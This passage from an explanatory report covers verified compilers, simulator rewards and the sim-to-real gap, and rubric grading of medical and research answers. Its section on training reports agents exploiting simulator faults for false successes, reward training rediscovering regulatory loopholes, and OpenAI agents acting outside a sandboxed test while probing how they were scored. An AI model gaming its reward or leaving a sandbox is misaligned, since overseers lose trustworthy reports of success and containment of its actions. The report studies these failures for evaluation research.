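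Both arguments show that verified software can still fail, but they can't establish how often it fails or whether it fails less often than other software.

### How many faults verification removes

The clearest evidence comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They ran the programs through several compilers and looked for compiler crashes and for compiled programs that gave wrong results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

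One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers have proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Early versions had faults in unverified parts. But Yang and colleagues, in a passage reproduced in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), report that CompCert had none of the middle-stage faults they found in every other compiler. By early 2011, they could no longer find any program that its development version mistranslated, after using the equivalent of about six years of computing time on a single processor.

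This is stronger evidence than the lean-zip experiment, because the researchers tested verified and unverified programs with the same tool and looked for the kind of error that the proofs rule out. But compilers are an unusually favourable case. A compiled program should behave like the original, and the programming language's definition already specifies that behaviour fairly precisely, while a hospital's scheduling system has no such definition to start from.

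The results for distributed systems are similar. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol faults in the verified systems and found none, whereas their review of known faults in mature unverified systems found many. Bhargavan reports a similar pattern in HACL*, an older cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Over nine years, most of the faults users found were in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, not in the 135,000 lines generated from verified code. Bhargavan helped to develop HACL*, so his account is not independent, but many outsiders have reviewed and tested the library.

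These comparisons can't be used to calculate what percentage of faults verification removes, because the developers of verified systems may be more careful or may have spent far more time on each line. Jones (2017) raised this objection to the study by Fonseca and colleagues in a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. He argued that a fair test would give different methods the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. Researchers and doctoral students spent many years writing and verifying HACL*, and nobody knows how many faults an unverified library would have after the same number of years of testing and review.

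## How does a simulator supply a reward, and how much of the learned skill carries over to the real world?

A simulator replaces the real world with a program, so developers can measure what happens in it. They define a good result, let a model try the task, and check what it achieved, without having to describe how to do the task well. This suits long tasks such as rebooking a flight, where it is hard to judge each step but easy to see whether the customer ended up with the right ticket.

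### From an action to a reward

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) define the parts of such an environment in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. The **state** is everything true of the environment at a given moment, such as the position of every object on a table. The model usually sees only part of the state, called an **observation**, such as a camera picture. The model chooses an **action**, and a **transition** rule determines the next state. The environment then calculates a **reward**. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the system is a Markov decision process.

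Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a simulated copy of a real tabletop with an SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The model receives two camera pictures and the positions of the arm's joints, and it chooses a movement 30 times a second. One instruction is "Place the flower pot next to the bottle opener". An attempt lasts at most 30 seconds, and the program counts it as a success under these conditions:

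- Seen from above, the edge of the pot is within 2 inches of the edge of the bottle opener.
- The pot has moved at least an inch, and the robot is no longer touching it.
- No other object has moved more than an inch.
- The result lasts for five seconds.

Hickok uses this check to test robots, but a developer could also use the result as a training reward. The program reads exact positions from the simulator's memory, so checker errors should be rare. Surrogate errors are still possible, because somebody had to choose the 2 inches. In another task, the robot must place an object between two others. Hickok says the object must end up centred, but the check accepts any position close to the line between the other two. If they are 10 inches apart, a spot on that line 3 inches from one of them passes.

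### Sandboxed software and environments played by a model

For office work or customer service, developers can use real software in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. τ-bench, a widely used example, tests agents, which are language models that act by using software tools. The agent works for an imaginary shop or airline, and a second model plays the customer. At the end, the database must be identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and the agent's messages must contain certain text, such as a price the customer asked for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, similarly runs a script that inspects the files and settings they leave behind.

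In such a sandbox, ordinary code carries out each action, so cancelling an order removes it from the database. But checking the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request that breaks company policy and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

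A language model can also simulate the whole environment, as it does in Simia, the system Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) built in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. The simulating model receives descriptions of the agent's tools, an example of a completed task and the conversation so far, and it invents a response to each action. If an airline's agent looks up a customer, for instance, the model makes up an email address, date of birth and payment card that fit the conversation. When the agent finishes, the same model judges whether the task was completed and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Developers no longer have to program each environment, but the reward again depends on an LLM judge.

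### The sim-to-real gap and its four parts

The **sim-to-real gap** is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and how it performs in the real setting. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write it as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π).

Here π is the policy, the system's way of choosing actions, and ψₛ and ψᵣ are its scores in the simulator and in reality. A robot that succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap can come from any of the four parts of the environment.

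| Part | Example for a robot arm | Example for a customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The real camera sits at a slightly different angle | Customers make typos or leave out details |
| Action | A motor responds late or moves too far | The real system offers several tools with similar names |
| Transition | The real cup is more slippery than the simulated one | A payment service times out halfway through |
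| Reward | The check ignores a scratch on the cup | The check ignores delays and fees |

All four are surrogate errors, because the simulated result can mislead even if the program reads it perfectly. The simulated parent who mentions dry nappies unprompted is an example of the observation gap.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with tests that gave agents requests in several languages. GPT-5 made errors on 13.5% of the English requests and 28.5% of the Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B on 5.5% and 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. These errors would not appear in a simulator whose customers all write in English.

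### How small errors add up

If a simulator has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Longer runs need much greater accuracy. An attempt in SO-101 Bench can involve 900 movements, and even with an error rate of one in a thousand movements, the simulator would make at least one error in 59% of such attempts.

The **simulation lemma** turns this reasoning into a limit on the sim-to-real gap. The name comes from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The version below is for runs with a fixed number of steps, *H*. It assumes that the simulator and reality have the same starting point, observations, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transitions. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of next states, after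 any action in any state. Then for every policy:

- If the only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the end, the expected rewards differ by at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴴ.
- If every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the expected totals differ by at most *εH*(*H* − 1)/2.

Both limits follow from comparing a run of the policy in reality with one in the simulator. While the two runs are in the same state, the policy behaves identically in both. We can pair up their random outcomes so that they also move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − *ε*. Runs that never separate earn the same reward, so in the first case the difference in expected reward can't exceed the probability that they separate. With *ε* = 0.01 and *H* = 100, this gives the 63% limit above. In the second case, an early separation can affect every later reward, so the limit grows with the square of the run's length.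 For the same values, it is 49.5 out of a possible 100.

These are worst cases. A robot that drops a cup can often pick it up again, but the lemma doesn't account for such recoveries. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy trained on real demonstrations and then tested in a simulator. On ordinary tasks, the policy overcame the simulator's inaccuracies by trying several times. It did worse on precision tasks, where a failed attempt has more serious consequences.

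The condition on *ε* is hard to satisfy because it has to hold for every state and action. Developers can measure a simulator's errors only on the runs they have collected, and training may lead a policy into states absent from those runs.

### Why training makes the gap worse

Suppose a simulated gripper sometimes pushes a cup slightly into the table. Physics simulators usually correct such overlaps by forcing the objects apart. In one attempt out of 500, this throws the cup into the air, and the program counts it as lifted. Before training, the fault adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the policy's success rate, so it is easy to miss. But training reinforces each of these false successes, so the policy may eventually push the cup into the table every time, even though this would not lift a real cup.

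Conversely, the simulator may drop cups that a real gripper would hold, and the policy then learns to avoid that grip. A trained policy keeps the movements that the simulator overrates and abandons those it underrates, so random errors in the two directions don't cancel out as they otherwise partly would.

Researchers have documented many cases of agents exploiting faults in a simulator. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box, hold on to it and ride it to look over the hiders' walls. In some games, the hiders used faults in how the simulator handled collisions to force the ramps out of the playing area.

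Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best programs found so far, was used to develop a program for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The search produced a program that applied a braking force too large for the simulator's number format. The simulator recorded the force as zero, so the program received a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

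The effect also occurs outside physics. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that training by reward rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes in simulated regulations, compared with 54% for the best method that generated the same number of answers without training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a sandboxed test acted outside the sandbox. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed this mainly to the agents' attempts to learn how the test scored them.

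### How well simulated robots predict real ones

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a simulator built to look like particular real scenes. On all but one task, the policies ranked in the same order in SIMPLER as on the real robot.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) later found much weaker agreement. It tested five policies on up to nine tasks, with 11,800 attempts across three simulators and 1,115 on real robots. The tests varied the lighting, picture quality, layout, instruction wording and objects. The average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

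The results behind these averages vary widely. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real-robot tests when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the lighting and picture quality changed. A correlation based on five policies is also imprecise, because one unusually good or bad policy can change it a lot.

Developers tend to report higher correlations for their own simulators. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 on three tasks. *X2Real*, whose developers matched the lighting, objects and robot to the real scene by hand, reports 0.96 for success on general tasks and 0.84 for the total score. SIMPLER also did well in its developers' tests, so a high correlation in one setting may not carry over to another.

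Even a perfect correlation doesn't mean the simulated scores are accurate. A simulator that adds 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate has a correlation of 1. Hickok ran five policies in the simulator and on the physical robot arm, and none of them had learned from data collected on that robot. The ranking was identical, but the simulator overstated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. A developer could use it to choose between two policies, but not to decide whether the better one was reliable enough to use.

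The real-world ranking is uncertain too, because chance could easily explain the difference in success rates. A language-model agent that could hand over grasping to a policy called Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 29 of 45 real attempts, compared with 24 of 45 for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

Policies can also do better in the real world than in simulation. On one task in *X2Real*, the policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. Hickok's policies, which had trained in the simulator, did better there than on the real arm. Policies seem to do best in the environment they trained in, so a simulator that is accurate for testing policies trained on real demonstrations may still overestimate how well policies trained in the simulator will do in the real world.

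### How simulated users compare with people

Simulated users usually make the agent's work easier. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks when real people played the customer. With most general-purpose models in that role, it completed more, up to 77.8%. People also sent more short messages than GPT-4o did (about 29% compared with 1%) and fewer polite ones (15% compared with 49%).

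The choice of simulated user can matter as much as the choice of agent. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven other models play the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer. An LLM judge found that the simulated customer had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successes. One customer volunteered a name and phone number at the start, although its instructions were to wait until the agent asked. Another said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never did.

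The customers' most common fault was giving information too early. This hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations with such customers, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average and asked slightly fewer questions. A model trained with these customers would earn its full reward without learning to ask for what it needs. Jain and Sandhu didn't train a model to confirm this, and the model that graded the customers had also written the grading criteria.

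Seshadri and colleagues tested whether simulated users predict which tasks are hard. They chose 18 τ-bench tasks on which an agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where its simulated rate was 0%, and only 39.0% of the time where it was 60%. The first result is partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose those tasks for having failed in all five simulated attempts, so the agent could only do as well or better with any other group of users. The second can't be explained as simply, but there were only three tasks at each level.

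Simulated users can also hide differences between groups of people, because a test with one kind of simulated customer gives a single success rate for everybody. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Even with a realistic customer, the reward would still not match people's judgements of success. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those it had marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. Participants' verdicts can also be wrong, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids, and only the database check would catch it.

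### How accurately a language model can play an environment

A language model that simulates an environment has to keep track of what each action changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 400 actions from 167 small software environments. For each action, a model received the current state and the action's code, and had to predict the message the agent would see and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the code to find the correct answers.

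All seven models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when an action changed nothing, but between 10% and 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes grew, from 36% to 72% with one change to no more than 4% with five. The models' overall scores, from 32.5% to 42.3%, look better than they are, because always predicting "no change" would score 25%.

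A wrong state can be hard to notice because the message may still be correct. Suppose an agent cancels an order, and the simulating model replies "Order cancelled" but doesn't return the item to stock. The error stays hidden from the agent until a later step depends on the stock level. When an action caused at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the seven models still gave a correct message 50% to 64% of the time.

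Each test began from the correct state, so errors could not build up as they would in a long conversation. If a model updates the state correctly 23% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three updates in a row right about 1% of the time.

However, the benchmark marks a whole prediction wrong if a single field is wrong, and some fields record the exact time the code ran, which a model can't predict. Many such mistakes would never affect an agent. The main results also come from models with their reasoning mode switched off, whereas Simia uses reasoning models.

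This may explain why training in such environments can work despite the errors. Li, Inan and colleagues trained a small model on office tasks, once with o4-mini playing the office software and once with the benchmark's own software. The model trained with o4-mini completed 64.7% of tasks involving two applications and 34.5% of those involving three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for the one trained with the benchmark's software. The researchers attribute the difference to the feedback. The software returned the same brief error message each time, while o4-mini returned an explanation of the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break.

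The differences are small, and the benchmark's software is itself a test environment. The experiment therefore shows that skills can carry over from an imagined office to a programmed one, but it doesn't test whether they would carry over to a working office with real colleagues and untidy files.

### Varying the simulator

One remedy is **domain randomization**, changing the simulator's settings at random during training. Each simulated cup might have a different weight and friction, and each camera a slightly different angle. A policy that relies on one exact value will fail in most runs. The hope is that a policy that copes with all these variations will handle real conditions as one more variation.

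OpenAI (2018) tested this in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, in which a robot hand learned entirely in simulation to turn a block to requested positions. With randomization, the real hand managed a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained without it. Randomization also increased the training needed from about three years of simulated experience to about 100. The policy trained with randomization still did much better in simulation, where it reached a median of 50 turns, the most that the test allowed.

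Randomization covers only what developers think to vary. If every version of the simulator throws cups into the air when they overlap with the table, changing the lighting won't stop a policy from exploiting that error. Hickok randomized the lighting, cameras, backgrounds and robot colours in most of the training demonstrations, and success rates were still higher in the simulator than in the real world.

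For software agents, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose similar variations, such as typos in customers' messages, tools with misleading names and services that sometimes time out. They offer this as a research programme and don't test whether agents trained this way do better in real use.

### Fitting the simulator to reality

Developers can also measure the real setting and adjust the simulator to match. Hickok photographed about 60 physical objects, turned the photographs into 3D models, and tuned their appearance and physical properties against the originals. This care seems to matter, since in a small study that Hickok cites, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90 for carefully built objects and scenes and 0.51 for a default reconstruction. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which calibrates a simulator to a two-armed humanoid robot, reports closely matched success rates, although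 one set of policies learned from real data and another from simulated data.

Another approach is to adapt the policies to the simulator before testing them there. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, a little extra training on simulated data raised REALM's average correlation with real results from 0.79 to 0.88. Too much made policies memorise fixed movements, which hid how well they would cope with something new.

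It is harder to make a simulator match people than objects. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play a customer and rewrote its instructions to reflect how their participants had behaved. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. This was a small first attempt, with 50 tasks. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did no better than the best general-purpose models.

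Liu, Hui and colleagues trained a small language model to simulate environments, using examples of actions and their correct results. It predicted the state correctly in 45.3% of cases, slightly more than the best of the much larger models, but like them it was almost always wrong when an action caused five or more changes. If the code for an action exists, running it is more reliable than asking a model to predict the result.

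### Checking in the real world

A simulator that matches past measurements can still be wrong about the behaviour that training produces, so developers need to test the trained policy in the real setting.

These tests don't have to repeat every simulated run. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a way to reduce the work of testing robots by running and scoring real trials automatically.

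The number of trials determines how small a gap such a check can detect. With 45 real attempts and a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate will usually fall within about 14 percentage points of the true one. That is enough to detect a gap of 31 points, the largest that Hickok found, but could easily miss a gap of 9 points. Confirming a gap that small would take several hundred real attempts, and simulators are popular largely because few developers can run that many.

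## How is an overall judgement of quality broken into a rubric, and does that make grading more reliable?

A simulator can supply a reward only if a program can measure the result. That is rarely possible for medical advice or a research report, so developers rely on a reader's opinion instead. A rubric splits that opinion into smaller questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows three levels of detail from educational assessment. Holistic marking gives one overall verdict. Analytic marking scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity. Atomic marking reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

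### From criteria to a score

To write a rubric, someone first has to decide what a good answer contains. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how doctors review example answers, explain what an ideal answer would do and point out failures. The company then turns their comments into criteria.

Rubric writers also give each criterion a weight. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, weights each criterion from −10 to 10 points, with negative points for errors and unsafe advice. Gunjal and colleagues, who had language models write their rubrics, used labels instead, with "essential" criteria counting 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3.

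An LLM judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks. HealthBench scores an answer as

score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / *W*

Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first criterion, *c*₁ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for all *k* criteria. *W* is the sum of the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

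Take the seven-month-old boy from the start of this report, who may have up to 5 ml of infant paracetamol at a time. One answer is detailed but recommends 10 ml, twice the limit. Another is short and safe. An invented rubric with only positive weights might grade them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Detailed answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose of at most 5 ml | 5 | Not met | Met |
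| Says to wait at least four hours between doses | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names signs that call for an ambulance | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Says to ring 111 if he seems dehydrated | 4 | Met | Met |
| Suggests plenty of fluids | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that fever is common in young children | 2 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | 20 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

The answer with the overdose wins even though the judge marked every criterion correctly. This surrogate error happens because, in a weighted sum, advice about fluids can make up for a double dose.

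A negative weight can reverse the order. If recommending more than 5 ml costs 5 points, the detailed answer falls to 10/20, or 0.50. A penalty of 2 points would leave it ahead at 0.65. The right penalty also depends on the rest of the rubric. If the writers added 20 points for further detail and only the detailed answer earned them, it would score 25/40, or 0.63, even with HealthBench's largest penalty of 10 points. The short answer would score 12/40, or 0.30.

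A veto sets the score to zero whenever an answer makes a particular mistake, so extra detail can't make up for it. But it also makes errors in the criterion itself matter much more. The NHS's advice to give 5 ml to an eight-month-old who weighs 7 kg breaks the weight rule by a small margin. A veto based on that rule would give zero both to an answer that repeated the official advice and to one that recommended ten times the dose.

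The way a rubric phrases mistakes also affects scores. Gunjal and colleagues turn mistakes into positive criteria, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a weight of 0.9. An empty answer meets all of these criteria, so it could score about 16% of the available points on a rubric with the average mix of criteria in their medical data.

### HealthBench and PaperBench

Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 grading criteria. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), which tests a treatment-planning system on part of the benchmark, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed over a year. They wrote most of the criteria for a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries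 in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 85% were each specific to a single conversation, and about 30% described content that an answer should avoid.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on a much longer task: reproducing the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. The researchers spent several weeks on each paper's rubric, working with one of the paper's original authors. The 20 rubrics together contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

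These criteria form a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This divides into the separate contributions, then experiments, and finally single checks. Each requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it. If a paper has two contributions with weights 3 and 1, and an agent scores 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second, its total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 0.625.

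Each check tests whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Matching results would be enough to show success, but Starace and colleagues include the other two kinds of check so that unfinished attempts earn partial credit. A high score can therefore come partly from code that never produced the right result. Grading only the code was a poor substitute for the whole test, since the two scores had a correlation of 0.48 for the one model compared.

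The best agent in 2025 scored 21.0%, though that result is now old. The rubrics show how much work it takes to make such a judgement checkable, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write them to the standard they wanted.

More recent scores come from *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan's health system and has 1,022 criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.627, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.613 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.574, while the average of the 18 models was 0.451. The models did worst on criteria about context, such as asking for missing information, and comparatively well on following instructions.

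An answer loses points for omissions as well as errors, so a score of 0.627 doesn't mean that 37% of the advice was wrong. The score also doesn't show how a doctor would have done. OpenAI made that comparison for HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark for clinicians' questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. In a separate comparison without a case-by-case rubric, physicians also preferred answers from the later GPT-5.5 Instant to those written by other physicians, but OpenAI ran that study too.

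### How often graders agree

Researchers often compare graders using F1. For the label "met", F1 combines the share of "met" labels that are correct with the share of truly met criteria that the grader labelled "met". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". If answers meet 70% of the criteria, a grader that always chooses "met" is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.41.

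For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues graded five partial reproductions by hand, then tested several LLM judges on the same criteria. The judge they chose, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marks. Grading a submission with o3-mini cost about $66, while a human expert would need tens of hours to grade one.

For HealthBench, physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 answers. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But the physicians graded only the 34 consensus criteria, so the result doesn't directly test the grader on the far more numerous criteria that each apply to a single conversation.

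Hisada and colleagues found that two physicians still often disagreed when grading advice with yes-or-no questions. The physicians graded the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Their kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Their total scores for an answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

All nine model graders did better than this when compared with the final verdicts, which a team including physicians settled after reviewing the disagreements. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, had a kappa of 0.70, and its total scores were off by 0.144 on average. But the comparison favours the models, because they were judged against corrected verdicts, while each physician was judged against one other fallible physician.

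A grader can also give different verdicts on the same answers. When Qwen3.8-27B marked a set of answers twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Changing the grader can shift every score in the same direction. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a strict GPT-5.1 judge marked fewer criteria as met than a judge calibrated to physicians did for all 11 models, and some models changed places in the ranking. Scores from two graders are therefore not comparable, even if both used the same rubric.

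### One rubric for everything, or one for each question

A developer can write a single rubric with criteria such as "the answer is concise" and "the answer contains correct information", and use it for every question. This takes little work, but the judge must still work out what the correct information is, which was the difficult part. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a generic rubric like this worked less well than training with rubrics written for each question.

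A rubric written for one question can name the exact dose or warning sign, but somebody has to write thousands of these rubrics, and each can contain mistakes. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice. Another rubric awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them.

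Specific criteria can also depend on where the patient lives. In one conversation about chest pain, the original rubric required the answer to give a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues graded 54 answers written for Japan against a direct translation of this rubric, and none met the requirement, which was worth 9 points. When they changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 answers met it. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the number. Most adults in Japan presumably know it, so some good answers may have failed even the corrected criterion.

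The direct translation and the adapted version ranked the 18 models in a similar order, although the leading commercial models gained most from the changes. But when Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with both versions, 17.7% of individual verdicts changed on criteria whose wording differed, compared with 7.3% on identical criteria. Such faults therefore matter most to anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer is good or to use the score as a reward.

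Models can write rubrics much faster than experts. Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference answer to each medical question and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. In training, these rubrics worked about as well as those written by physicians. Rubrics written without a reference answer did worse, so the model still depended on the expertise in that answer.

Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench's criteria to Japan. Specialists accepted 80.7% of its proposals and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians, who couldn't see where each criterion had come from, objected to 5.0% of the accepted proposals and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites. The model's result is impressive, but it was revising criteria that physicians had already chosen. The specialists might also have thought of other criteria without a draft in front of them.

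GPT-5.5 tended to add conditions and lengthen criteria, while the physicians removed duplicates, split criteria that combined two requirements, and changed weights. This doesn't show that models can't make the physicians' kinds of changes, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to leave the weights and basic structure alone.

Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are also bad at predicting dangerous mistakes. Removing the criteria about mistakes from their model-written rubrics didn't reduce the benefit of training, possibly because the trained model rarely made the mistakes those criteria described.

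### Why splitting a judgement can help

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for adding up separate marks in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of the studies he describes, 80 people predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten pieces of information, such as test scores and earlier grades. On average, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Putting the ten pieces of information on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. In another study, an admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with how professors later rated the students. An equally weighted sum of three facts about each applicant reached 0.48.

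Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they see. Someone who reads a whole application may be impressed by a detail in one case and ignore it in the next, whereas adding up scores applies the same weights to every case. The exact weights often matter little, as long as each one has the right sign. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues found that their rubrics worked about as well in training without the labels for how important each criterion was.

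Splitting a judgement also lets some mistakes cancel out. Suppose a grader has a 10% chance of misjudging each of 12 equally weighted criteria, and the mistakes are independent. The typical error in the total is √(0.1 × 0.9/12), or about 9 percentage points. A single pass-or-fail verdict with the same error rate would be completely wrong one time in ten. Mistakes don't cancel if they all shift the score in the same direction, as a very strict judge's do.

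Dawes's results apply best when a higher score on each factor is better, whatever the other scores are. That is roughly true of test scores and earlier grades, but not of the advice about paracetamol, because good advice about fluids does little to help a parent who gives a double dose. Dawes could also check his sums against what happened to the students later, whereas HealthBench's developers can check its scores only against physicians' opinions.

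Research on marking students' work also supports splitting, though less strongly. In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make marking more consistent, especially if they are analytic, written for a specific topic, and accompanied by examples or training for the markers. They also concluded that a rubric doesn't by itself ensure that marks measure what they are supposed to. But Khaled Barkaoui's *Rating Scale Impact on EFL Essay Marking* (2007) found that four teachers marking English essays agreed more when they gave a single overall mark.

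The most direct evidence about LLM judges comes from Gunjal and colleagues. They took answers to about 3,000 HealthBench questions that practitioners had approved, and edited each one to make a worse version. They had judges of various sizes rate both versions from 1 to 10. With a rubric, every judge rated the better version higher more often, and the smallest judges improved the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less.

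In this test, each judge read the criteria and then gave one overall rating, rather than scoring each criterion and adding up the points. The result shows that judges benefit from being given criteria, but it doesn't test Dawes's claim that adding up separate scores works better than an overall impression. Small judges may also benefit partly because the rubrics, which a stronger model wrote, contain medical knowledge that small models lack.

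### Sadler's case against preset criteria

The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that no fixed list of criteria can reproduce an expert's judgement. He notes that many teachers have seen work that strikes them as brilliant overall earn only moderate marks on the separate criteria, and mediocre work do well on each of them.

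Sadler gives several reasons for this mismatch. Any list of criteria leaves out many others that could matter, and a teacher may discover that one of these is important only after reading a particular essay. The teacher then has to ignore it or hide it in the mark for another criterion. Criteria also overlap, so a student may lose marks for both logic and organisation because of one confused argument. Experts don't seem to combine qualities by any simple formula either. They judge the work as a whole first and find the reasons for their verdict afterwards.

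A supporter of rubrics can reply that when the total and the overall impression disagree, either could be wrong, and Dawes's studies suggest that it is often the impression. This reply is strongest where a later outcome can show which was right, as it did with the students' grades. An essay has no such outcome, and Sadler considers the judgement of experienced readers the best standard available.

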